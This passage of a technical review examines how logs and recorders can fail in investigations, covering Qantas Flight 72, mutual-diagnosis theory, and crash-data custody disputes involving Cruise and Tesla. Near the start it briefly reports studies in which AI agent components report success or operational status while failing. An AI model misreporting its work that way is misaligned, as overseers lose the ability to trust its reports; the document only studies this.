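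More recent fault-injection studies mostly test whether a person or program can diagnose a failure, but they also keep the ground truth outside the log. *RoboDx* (2026) uses hidden checks of a simulated robot's behaviour. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) plants faults in AI agents and stores the true fault in a separate file that the diagnostic program is never given.

*BT-Agent* (2026) simulates a robot in which some skills are made to report success without finishing the job, much as modules did in the failed handoffs that Li and colleagues studied. Rule-based logging would miss this kind of fault because the start and end messages would both be in order. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI agents, where the failing component reported itself as operational in every case observed. The paper covers only silent failures, so it shows that the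 pattern exists but not how common it is.

### What recording costs a moving machine

Cooper and Levy (2022) argue in *Fast or Accurate?* that a fast system cannot log everything, which limits how far more logging can fill these gaps. A driverless car's networked computers have to combine data from many sensors. Taking longer over this gives the car a more accurate picture but delays its decisions. Logging competes with controlling the car for the same computing resources. Cooper and Levy therefore doubt that a car can guarantee a record of "all information relevant to the event", as the US road safety regulator requested in 2016. They want regulators to set standards for logging before cars go on sale.

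The argument establishes that logging adds overhead, but not how much. Small status reports add little. In *ROSGuard* (2025), a robot software module read counters of its own processor activity and published them to another module. The overhead was low as long as it did this no more than 2,000 times a second.

*Building A Multi-Sensor Platform For Autonomous Driving Research* (2026) describes a test vehicle whose cameras produced about 3.1 gigabytes of data per second before compression, or about 11 terabytes per hour.

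Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ros2probe*, measured what recording does to robots that run ROS 2, the most widely used robotics framework. Its standard recorder receives messages in the same way as any other module, so the sender has to transmit an additional copy. If each message has size s and the sender transmits f of them per second, recording adds

s × f

to the network traffic. A laser scanner that sends 2.72 megabytes 20 times a second uses about 435 megabits per second, and recording it doubles this to 870, close to the limit of a one-gigabit link. A full set of driving sensors at 830 megabits per second would need 1,660. When the link was saturated, standard tools caused the module that needed the data to lose as many as 38.5% of its messages. This is the competition that Cooper and Levy describe, though here it is for network capacity.

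Small computers reach other limits first. On a Raspberry Pi, a standard tool that only counted messages used 42% of the processor's capacity at 1,000 messages per second. The memory card could not keep up with recording even at half that rate, so unsaved messages piled up in RAM.

Yu and colleagues also found that the standard recorder and the receiving module can lose different messages, which matters more for a reconstruction. When they made the network drop about 10% of messages at random, the two had similar overall loss rates, but only 9% of the messages that the module lost were also missing from the recording. An investigator could therefore find an obstacle warning in the recording and wrongly conclude that the planning module had received it.

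Their own tool avoids both problems by copying messages as they pass through the receiving computer's network connection. It caused no losses at saturation and identified every message that the module had missed. It still used some processor time, and it captures only what modules send each other, not what happens inside them.

Designers also have to choose when to save each line. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a program that waits for every line to be saved runs more slowly, while one that carries on may lose its last unsaved lines in a crash. Compression can make the wait longer. In ground tests for a spacecraft experiment, *Learning in Orbit* (2026) found that compressing a 5-gigabyte recording delayed its completion by about ten minutes. The team also worried that the recording's database could be left in a state that made its data hard to recover, so they switched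 compression off and compressed the files later, before sending them to Earth.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that approves or refuses the actions of AI agents. The service saved each decision before returning it, and saving took about 45% of the processing time per decision at low load. In 70 runs with planted faults such as crashes and full storage, the service never returned a decision that was missing from the record. When Shaw instead let the database confirm each record before saving it, database crashes erased seven decisions over five runs, and the log's integrity check still passed. All the measurements come from one laptop.

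Shaw's service does not answer if it cannot save a record. That is reasonable for a refund request, but a car has to brake even when its storage is full. A car that acts before saving its record risks losing the last few hundred milliseconds before a violent impact. In Tempe, losing the final 300 milliseconds of the log would have removed both the system's alert and the operator taking the wheel.

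## Qantas Flight 72 and the unit that reported bad data as valid

Pecchia's planted bugs showed that software often produces a wrong output without logging an error. In an aircraft, other computers may act on a wrong output within a fraction of a second, as happened on 7 October 2008 aboard Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The fullest account is *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

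The A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which the pilots' controls send electrical signals to computers that move most of the control surfaces. These computers get their flight data from three *air data inertial reference units* (ADIRUs) of the same design. The air data part of each unit uses sensors on the outside of the aircraft to calculate values such as airspeed and altitude. The inertial part uses motion sensors inside the unit to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation. Within each unit, both parts depend on the same processor.

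At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began to send false values while the aircraft was flying at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The pilots then received repeated stall and overspeed warnings, though nothing else suggested the aircraft was near either condition. The airspeed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display.

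At 12:42:27 the nose suddenly dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed at 12:45:08. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed at 13:32. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

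Data from the flight recorder ruled out pilot input and turbulence as causes of the dives. The captain moved the sidestick only after each dive had begun, and the acceleration data had none of the rapid scatter that turbulence produces. The elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down, had moved because the flight control computers commanded it. The recorder did not store those commands, so investigators had to work out why the computers had issued them.

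### How an altitude became an angle

The *angle of attack* is the angle at which the air meets the wing. If it becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. An A330 normally cruises at an angle of 2 to 3 degrees. The recorder held 42 false angles from unit 1, most of them exactly 50.625 degrees. Each dive came immediately after one of these.

The repeated number turned out to be a clue to the cause. A unit sends each value as a "word" of 32 bits. Eight bits form a label that identifies the quantity, and 19 are available for its value. The rest indicate the source, whether the data is valid, and whether an error has crept in during transmission. The same value bits mean different things under different labels:

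| Bit | Under the altitude label | Under the angle label | Setting for 37,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 32,768 ft | 45° | 1 |
| 26 | 16,384 ft | 22.5° | 0 |
| 25 | 8,192 ft | 11.25° | 0 |
| 24 | 4,096 ft | 5.625° | 1 |
| 23 to 20 | 2,048 to 256 ft | 2.8° to 0.35° | 0 |

In binary, the aircraft's altitude was

37,000 = 32,768 + 4,096 + 128 + 8.

When labeled as an angle, the two largest terms become 45 + 5.625 = 50.625 degrees. The other two are missing because the flight data recorder did not store the angle's smallest bits. Later, as the aircraft passed through 12,492 feet, the recorder stored a false angle of 16.875 degrees, which fits the altitude in the same way.

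The false values for Mach number (the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) were stronger evidence. They changed as the aircraft descended, and 88% of them had exactly the same bits as the altitude at that moment. Random corruption would not follow the altitude like this. But only 28% of the false airspeeds matched, and several of the later false angles did not match at all. The ATSB concluded that unit 1 had probably been labelling one quantity's value as another quantity, at least for many of the false values.

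Investigators also worked out where in the unit this happened:

- The unit uses the angle of attack to correct its altitude, so an angle that was already false at that stage would have disturbed the altitude. The recorded altitudes showed no such effect, so the error came after the calculations.
- The unit is supposed to mark any Mach number above 1 as invalid. Two false values of 1.016 got through unmarked, although a related check worked normally during the landing. The error therefore came after these checks.
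- The recorders reject any word that fails the check for transmission errors. They accepted the false values, so the error came before the unit added the bit used for that check.

All this suggested that the fault occurred in the processor module as it assembled the words. This module was also the only part of the unit that could directly affect the air data, the inertial data and the stored fault messages, all of which had gone wrong.

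### Why the filter accepted the false angle

The A330 has three primary flight control computers, and each receives the angle of attack from all three units. For most other quantities, they use the median of the three values, so one wildly false value does little harm. For the angle of attack, they instead averaged the values from units 1 and 2. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong in the same way, which would make the median wrong too.

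A filter protected this average from false values. If the angle from unit 1 or unit 2 differed too much from the median, the computer ignored the current angles and used its last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, the computer also rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, the computer took a new average from units 1 and 2. It accepted this one sample without comparing it with unit 3 or limiting how far it could jump.

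The filter could handle a single short spike, because the spike was gone by the time the computer took its new sample. It could also handle an angle that stayed wrong, because the computer rejected the unit after one second. It failed if a short spike ended and another was present 1.2 seconds after the first had started. The new average was then

(50.6° + 2.3°) / 2 ≈ 26°.

The median angle of attack would have been about 2.3 degrees. The value of 26 degrees triggered two protective functions, one to prevent a stall and the other to stop the nose from pitching up at high speed. Together they moved the elevators by 10 degrees (4 + 6) and overrode the captain's sidestick for about 1.8 seconds.

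The 1.2-second spacing is an inference. Unit 1 sent its angle 16 times a second, but the flight data recorder stored only one angle a second, so it could not show the exact shape or timing of the spikes. Airbus tried different spike patterns in an engineering simulator to see which reproduced the recorded elevator movements. To reproduce the first dive, the second spike had to continue for about 0.4 seconds after the computer took its new sample. The second dive needed a more complicated pattern with at least four spikes. Such patterns are sufficient to explain the dives, but others might also fit.

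Airbus had added the 1.2-second hold to fix a problem found on a December 1991 test flight of the closely related A340, when sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct data from unit 1. When Airbus assessed the new filter, it considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them. In its experience, a flight had very few spikes, if any. Flight 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the filter's weakness led to a dive. Airbus redesigned the filter afterwards.

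### What the unit recorded about itself

*Built-in test equipment* (BITE) is the part of an aircraft unit that checks the unit for faults. When BITE on an A330 detects a fault, the unit can mark the affected data as invalid so that other systems ignore it. The unit also sends messages to the flight warning and central maintenance systems, and BITE stores a message in the unit's memory for engineers to read later.

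This worked for unit 1's inertial data, which the unit marked as invalid within about five seconds, and the pilots received a message about an inertial fault. It mostly failed for the air data. The flight data recorder shows intermittent failure indications for about a minute, then none for the next 25 minutes, although the false values continued. Both dives happened during those 25 minutes. The ATSB's summary explains that none of the BITE tests were designed to detect this kind of problem in the air data.

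Because the warning was partial, the pilots followed the instructions for an inertial fault. They switched the captain's display to inertial data from unit 3, which left the air data from unit 1 in use. The overhead panel had a separate warning light for air data faults, but only unit 1 could turn it on, and unit 1 never did. The first message about faulty air data came from unit 3 at 13:13, half an hour after the first dive.

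Investigators later read unit 1's memory at the manufacturer's laboratory in Los Angeles. It contained no fault messages from the flight, although the central maintenance system had received two from the unit at 12:40. The ATSB attributes this to a problem with storing the messages, not with running the tests.

Several routine entries were also missing. The unit had no record of aligning its motion sensors in Singapore or updating its navigation data at shutdown, and no hourly temperature readings after the false values began. Its counter of operating time should have reached 14.8 hours, but when the laboratory switched the unit on, the counter showed a time about 40 minutes after takeoff. An investigator who relied on this memory would have found no sign of the failure and would have had trouble establishing that the unit was running when it occurred. The gaps would not have shown when the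 problem started either, because the missing alignment entry and the counter reading both date from well before the first false value.

Unit 1 also sent false reports about other equipment. It reported faults in both GPS receivers, but the receivers' own memories had recorded none. It reported failed heaters on several external sensors, but engineers tested the computer that controls those heaters and found nothing wrong. Some of these reports may have had the same cause as the false angles. The unit sends the status of the heaters as single bits in one word, with 0 for a fault, so a number placed in that word by mistake would look like a set of heater failures. The false overspeed warnings also came from a bit in this word, not from the measured speed.

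Even the flight control computers recorded faults, although they had no physical defect that could have caused the dives. Each computer has a command channel, which calculates and sends orders, and a monitor channel, which repeats the calculation as a check. The channels read the angle of attack at slightly different moments, so when the reading jumped to 26 degrees, their calculated elevator positions briefly differed. The computers reported this difference as a fault.

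The airline's maintenance staff in Sydney could see the fault messages while the aircraft was still flying. They noticed that many of the messages involved unit 1, but they also saw conflicting information about the elevators. They eventually suggested that the pilots could switch off flight control computer 3. The pilots did so at 13:20, but the warnings continued.

### Evidence from outside the unit

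Two recorders on the aircraft stored flight data, and comparing them showed how unit 1 had marked its output. When the unit marked a value as invalid, the flight data recorder usually took that value from another unit. The *quick access recorder*, which airlines use for routine monitoring, kept recording most values from unit 1 even when they were marked invalid. False air data appeared on both recorders, so unit 1 must have marked most of it as valid. False inertial data appeared on the quick access recorder throughout but almost vanished from the flight data recorder after the first few seconds, so the unit must have marked most of it as invalid.

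The quick access recorder could not correctly represent angles above 45 degrees, so it stored 50.625 degrees as 5.801. An investigator with only this recorder might have thought the false angles were too small to cause a dive.

Units 2 and 3 had complete memories and no faults of their own. The three units exchange altitude and true airspeed, and each checks what it receives from the others. Four seconds after the trouble began, units 2 and 3 both recorded that at least one of these values was not arriving from unit 1 at the proper rate. At 13:12 both recorded that unit 1 had marked one of the values as invalid, and at 13:23 unit 2 received a value outside the possible range. These entries are good evidence that unit 1 was faulty, but the units do not exchange the angle of attack, so units 2 and 3 had no record of the values that caused the dives.

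All three primary flight control computers and both autopilot computers also recorded problems with unit 1, and none recorded a problem with unit 2 or 3. These records could not show exactly what was wrong. For instance, the autopilot disconnected because some value from unit 1 differed from the corresponding values from the other units, but its computer did not record which value. The printed summary of fault messages left out even more, giving times only to the nearest minute and listing each message only the first time it appeared.

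Investigators also checked whether unit 1 had received bad data. The angle-of-attack sensor and the wiring passed their tests. A fault outside the unit was already unlikely, because the false values had affected many quantities at once, and those quantities came from separate sensors over separate wires.

### Bench tests and two similar events

The investigators tried not to destroy evidence while they examined unit 1. They removed it from the aircraft before downloading data from the other systems, because switching the power back on might have erased something. They also tried each test on an equivalent unit before running it on unit 1. Unit 1 passed all the tests, which included heat, cold, vibration and electromagnetic interference.

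The test results do not show that the unit was working properly in flight. The failure lasted only until someone switched the unit off, and the unit worked normally when it was next switched on. The tests could rule out permanent damage, but they could reproduce a temporary failure only if they recreated whatever had triggered it.

Two similar events provided better evidence. The first involved the same unit on the same aircraft, on 12 September 2006. The crew reported stall and overspeed warnings and constantly changing messages, but the aircraft did not dive. Engineers tested the unit, found no fault and returned it to service, where it worked for two more years without a reported problem. Only the crew's description and the printed fault summary survived.

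The other event occurred on 27 December 2008, on another Qantas A330 with a different unit. Following a new procedure for this failure, the crew switched off the unit's air data 28 seconds after the false values began. The unit's memory again had no fault messages from the flight, and several routine entries were missing. This makes it unlikely that mishandling after Flight 72 caused the gaps in unit 1's memory.

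These were the only known cases in more than 128 million hours of operation, and two of the three involved the same unit out of about 8,000. If every unit had been equally likely to fail in this way, the chance that at least two of three failures would involve the same unit would be about

3 / 8,000 ≈ 1 in 2,700.

The ATSB drew a similar conclusion without giving a figure. Most of the other units ran the same software, so a software bug should have shown up in many of them. Something about the hardware of the two affected units probably made them vulnerable. Their processor modules came from adjacent production batches and were only 42 apart in the build sequence. But the manufacturer kept no records of the individual components in each module, so nobody could determine how many other units were equally similar.

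### What investigators never determined

The ATSB could not establish exactly how the processor came to mix up labels and values. Northrop Grumman, which made the units, identified 24 ways this could have happened in the air data and considered only one plausible. In that scenario, halves of two different words were combined while waiting in a queue. This would explain many of the false values, but not the heater faults or the false inertial data.

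Investigators did not find out what triggered the failure. They considered software bugs, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature and vibration, and found each unlikely. All three events had happened within 1,000 kilometres of Learmonth, which is near a powerful naval radio station, so they also looked closely at interference from the station. At Flight 72's position, the station's signal would have induced a current in the aircraft's wiring about 25,000 times smaller than the units had to withstand for certification.

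The remaining possible cause was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip in the processor module. Such a particle can change data in a chip without damaging it, which would fit a failure that ended when the power went off. Later processor modules could detect and correct some errors of this kind, but those in the two affected units could not. There was too little evidence to say whether a particle had been involved, and the unit's own fault messages might not have settled the question even if it had stored them properly.

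Northrop Grumman then had to improve the fault detection without knowing the exact cause. According to the ATSB's record of the safety issue (2011), the company considered comparing the labels and values that a unit sent out with those it should have sent. This would have targeted the problem directly, but in tests it interfered with the unit's fastest tasks. The company instead made an existing check of the unit's transmissions more sensitive. If this check detects a serious failure in one part of the unit, that part stops sending data and the other part reports the failure.

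### When units test one another

Investigators could identify unit 1 as faulty because several other computers had records about it. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966; journal version 1967) worked out mathematically how many such records an investigator needs in the general case, where any of the computers might be faulty.

Their model describes a system of n units that test one another. Each test returns 0 for "healthy" or 1 for "faulty". A healthy unit always returns the correct result, but a faulty unit can return either one, whatever the condition of the unit it tests, so its result carries no information. Faulty units include compromised units whose attacker chooses the results to mislead.

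Suppose that at most t units are faulty. Preparata and colleagues proved that the test results can always identify every faulty unit only if

n ≥ 2t + 1,

which means that the healthy units must outnumber the faulty ones. Two units are not enough to identify one fault, because if each reports that the other is faulty, either could be right. The same problem arises with any group of 2t units. If they split into two equal halves, and each half reports that its own members are healthy and the other half is faulty, the results look the same whichever half is telling the truth.

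At least t other units must also test each unit. If fewer did, all of the units testing it could be faulty. The unit itself could then be either healthy or faulty without the total number of faulty units exceeding t, and no reliable test would show which. Hakimi and Amin (1974) showed in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* that these two conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other.

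The simplest example is a ring of three units, in which A tests B, B tests C, and C tests A. No two of them test each other. With n = 3 and t = 1, both conditions hold. These are the possible results:

| Faulty units | A's test of B | B's test of C | C's test of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| A and B | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

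If at most one unit is faulty, the results always show which one, if any, because no two of the first four rows can produce the same results. For example, if the results are 0, 0, 1, only A can be faulty. C correctly reports A as faulty, and B correctly reports C as healthy.

The reasoning fails when two units are faulty. Suppose A and B are faulty. A wrongly reports that B is healthy, B wrongly reports that C is faulty, and C correctly reports that A is faulty. The results are 0, 1, 1, which are also possible if C is the only faulty unit. An investigator who assumes that only one unit is faulty will replace C, the only unit that works.

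In a larger ring, the test results can identify some faulty units even when they cannot identify all of them. With five units and at most two faults, they can always identify at least one. For example, suppose three tests in a row give 0, 0, 1. The unit that received the 1 must be faulty. If it were healthy, the unit that tested it would be faulty, and so would the two units before that, because each had passed a faulty unit. That would make three faults, more than the assumed maximum. An engineer can replace the faulty unit and run the tests again, but an investigator usually cannot do this after an accident, especially if the fault has disappeared.

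The A330's units did not test one another in this way, so the ring is only a model of the problem. Units 2 and 3 checked a small part of unit 1's output, and the flight control computers did most of the comparing. But unit 1 did make false reports about the GPS receivers and the heaters, which shows why a faulty unit's reports about others carry no weight in the model.

The model also assumes that a healthy unit's tests always give the right answer, which is hard to achieve when a fault is intermittent. Unit 1's air data was correct between the spikes, so a check at most moments would have found nothing wrong. The flight control computers were working as designed and repeatedly detected that unit 1's angle of attack was wrong. They never rejected the unit's air data on that basis because no spike lasted more than a second.

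### Faults that identical units share

The condition n ≥ 2t + 1 is useful only if there are rarely more than t faults at once. Engineers often justify this by assuming that units fail independently. If each of three units has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about

3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 in 100 million.

A *common-cause fault* affects several units for the same reason, such as a mistake in their shared software. Suppose that 1% of each unit's failures come from a cause that affects all three. The chance of such a failure is 1% of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in 100 million, which is more than 30 times the chance of two independent failures. Adding more identical units would reduce the threat from independent failures but not from the shared cause.

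Such faults can also mislead an investigator more than independent ones. Two units that fail independently will probably give different false values, which shows that something is wrong, but two that fail for the same reason may agree, and the healthy unit will then look faulty in a comparison. On the A340 test flight in 1991, the sensors were wrong together because of their positions on the aircraft, and the computers rejected the only correct unit. The safety analysis for the final filter covered the case of two units giving false angles at once, but put its probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

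Units 2 and 3 had the same kind of BITE as unit 1, so they would have been no better at detecting mislabeled air data of their own. If all three units had developed this fault together, all three memories might have been empty. Computers that record one another's messages would have the same weakness if they all ran the same software.

The common-cause fault on Flight 72 was in the flight control computers. All three used the same filter, with the same weakness. Airbus had different teams write the software for the command and monitor channels to guard against shared mistakes. But both teams worked from the same specification, and the weakness was in the filter's design, so having two versions didn't protect against it. Computer 1 was in charge during the first dive and computer 2 during the second, and both accepted the false angles.

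The standby instruments were better protected because they had their own external probe and motion sensors and did not depend on any of the three units. The captain used the standby instruments for the rest of the flight.

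## Crash records held by the manufacturer in the Cruise and Tesla cases

After Flight 72, a government agency decided who would examine the faulty unit and in what order. A modern car may instead send its records wirelessly to its manufacturer, which can end up with the only usable copy. *Custody* of a record means who holds it, who can read, change or delete it, and who can prove what happened to it. Custody was in dispute after a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, and again in a lawsuit over a Tesla that killed a young woman in Florida in 2019. Both cars recorded their crashes in detail, but investigators can make only limited use of an accurate record if they cannot get all of it.

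### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a pedestrian was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against a red light when a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

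Cruise and GM hired two firms to investigate. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash itself, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials and reporters. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing to a California regulator, after blacking out parts of Exponent's. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their data into one timeline. These are the main events, with times measured from the taxi's impact with the pedestrian:

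| Seconds | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | | Predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian meet, but the system does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | | System stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | System commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | Front bumper hits her; system records a side impact |
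| 0.23 | | Left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | Taxi stops |
| 1.83 | | Taxi starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | | Left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | | System responds to the wheel slip by slowing down |
| 8.8 | 0 | Final stop |

According to Exponent, the taxi could have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The published figures support this. To stop within 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) from 18.4 mph (8.2 metres per second), it needed a steady deceleration of

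8.2² / (2 × 6.6) ≈ 5.1 m/s²,

or about 6.8 if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. A car can manage either on a dry road.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, explains why the taxi moved again. After a collision, a collision detection module determines whether the taxi should pull out of traffic or stay where it is, based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case the module classed a frontal impact as a side impact and instructed the taxi to pull over.

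The module had worked out the point of impact from the objects the taxi was tracking just before the collision. By then the system was tracking the pedestrian only intermittently, and the taxi's body blocked its lidar's view of much of the area in front of the bumper. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent also identified an error about the taxi's position as one of the causes.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. As in Tempe, the system had recorded a wrong conclusion while working as its designers intended. But other parts of the taxi recorded evidence against that conclusion. The left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 20 mph while the taxi never exceeded 7.7 mph. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the perception system briefly detected her legs without identifying or tracking them. The software never recognised that someone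 was trapped, but the wheel slip eventually made the taxi stop. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Evidence from outside the taxi confirmed that it had moved. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from the taxi's final position. One of Cruise's engineers pointed out that people without technical training could tell that the taxi had moved by comparing video from before the impact with a social media video of where it ended up.

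Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and reported that an updated version would have kept the taxi stationary. It estimated from past driving data and simulations that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. An outsider would need Cruise's data and software to check either claim.

### What Cruise knew and what it showed

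Within five hours of the crash, Cruise had four recordings that it went on to use:

| Recording | Ready | Who received or saw it | Shows the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-second clip | Within seconds | Remote operators | No |
| 14-second clip | 9:32 p.m. | Police, that night | No |
| 21-second clip (the 14-second clip, slowed down) | 10:04 p.m. | Reporters | No |
| 45 seconds from nine cameras | 2:14 a.m. | NHTSA; city police, fire and transport agencies | Yes, in one of the nine views |

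All of these were genuine. The 14-second clip corrected early news reports, which had blamed the taxi without mentioning the Nissan, but it ended before the taxi pulled forward. Police could have impounded the taxi, but they let Cruise take it back to its own premises in exchange for a copy of this clip. Cruise then downloaded the complete recording itself.

Some of Cruise's contractors apparently knew about the dragging almost at once. Remote operators in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving, and one later told Cruise that the taxi "was already pulling over to the side". At 3:45 a.m., an engineer worked out from the remote operators' data that the taxi had probably moved one to two car lengths with the pedestrian underneath, and he posted this in an online channel with 77 employees. By then the full recording had been ready for an hour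 and a half, but Cruise's system sent no notification until 6:28 a.m., when the rest of the taxi's data had finished uploading.

More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed the dragging. Senior leaders discussed it soon afterwards and decided not to correct the company's public statement. For much of that day, Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters that the taxi had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

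Cruise also briefed regulators that day. Its staff planned to play the full recording and answer questions but not to bring up the dragging themselves. Notes from a preparatory meeting show that a company lawyer considered it the "Biggest issue candidly". At the NHTSA meeting, the video kept cutting out because of a poor internet connection, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. NHTSA learned of it only after Cruise sent the full recording at 1:40 p.m.

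Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging as well, although the rules required "post-crash details". The paralegal who wrote them told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first one. Koopman points out that a deputy general counsel and the communications director had both approved that draft.

Cruise had no reliable record of what it had shown its regulator, although its taxi had recorded its own movements to a fraction of a second. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says that Cruise played it a video that left out the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. Many Cruise employees said they had played the full recording in their meetings with officials. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that they had at least tried to, but a forensic review of Cruise's systems could not determine which video the DMV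 had seen. Quinn Emanuel also could not establish who had looked at the contractor's photos, because Cruise's database recorded logins but not which files people viewed.

Quinn Emanuel, which was working for Cruise and GM, found no evidence that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but it did not interview the regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports both present Cruise as favourably as possible. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, argues that whatever happened with the regulators, Cruise at some point began to mislead the public intentionally. There is good evidence for this, since Cruise's leaders decided the morning after the crash not to correct the company's public statement.

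The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the DMV's reasons included the failure to disclose the dragging. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive had resigned, nine other executives had lost their jobs and Cruise had laid off 24% of its employees. By then, the US Justice Department was among the agencies investigating.

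### Tesla's collision snapshot

In the Tesla case, people outside the company did not have the main record for more than five years. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and steering but leaves the driver responsible for the car. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

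After a crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer normally packs camera footage, sensor readings and other data into a single file, called a *collision snapshot*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) sets out Tesla's account of what happens next:

1. The car compresses the snapshot and sends it to Tesla.
2. Tesla's system lists it in an index under the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer.
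3. The system unpacks the snapshot and distributes the files across its servers, where it indexes them under an ID number for the trip.
4. Tesla can use the files to make an *augmented video*, which adds what the car detected and planned to the camera footage.

Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that once Tesla's servers acknowledge receiving the crash data, the car "unlinks" its own copy, which marks it for deletion. The contents can survive in the computer's memory until new data overwrites them, but finding them takes specialist skill. This procedure is standard for Teslas, and it leaves the company with the only copy that is easy to use.

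The car in Key Largo followed this procedure. It crashed at 9:14 p.m. Florida time. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* reports that access logs from Tesla's servers show the snapshot had arrived by 9:16 p.m.

### How the plaintiffs recovered the data

Corporal David Riso, who led the police investigation, testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and gave him the wording for a letter requesting data. Tesla's response did not include the snapshot. In June 2019, Riso took the car's Autopilot computer and its touchscreen computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data onto a drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Evidence from the computer contradicted him, and Tesla withdrew his account.

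Switching the computer on risked destroying evidence. It might have installed an update, for example, and overwritten the deleted snapshot. Investigators were careful about restoring power after Flight 72 for much the same reason.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and in May 2023 their lawyers began asking for the crash data and an augmented video. Tesla found footage from the forward cameras and some diagnostic logs, but its indexes listed no snapshot under either ID number. Tesla concluded that the car had never sent one. This was a mistake similar to treating a clean log as proof that nothing failed, because the entry could also have been empty because something had gone wrong with the index.

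In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both computers from the police, who had kept them for five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The plaintiffs' technical consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected strongly. He worked instead from a forensic copy of the computer's memory, which left the original untouched. In October he found the deleted data within minutes, along with the acknowledgement showing that Tesla had received it.

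The recovered data also included the snapshot's name, its location on Tesla's servers and its *checksum*, a short code calculated from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if the file does. The plaintiffs could ask Tesla for that specific file and check that they received the same one. Tesla eventually found the snapshot on its servers and admitted that it had been there all along.

### What the data showed

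Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, but its article draws on the trial transcript. The data showed that Autopilot was steering and that McGee did not brake or take over the steering. The car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering, but Autopilot stayed on, and there was no record of an alert telling him to take over.

In the augmented video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, and plans a path straight through the parked SUV. The plaintiffs also argued that separate log data showed the radar detecting the SUV from more than 350 feet. The table shows how hard the car would have had to brake from 62 mph (27.7 metres per second) after each detection:

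| Detection | Distance | Time to impact | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUV, by radar (plaintiffs' claim) | 350 ft | 3.8 s | 3.6 m/s² |
| Vehicle, in the video | 170 ft | 1.9 s | 7.4 m/s² |
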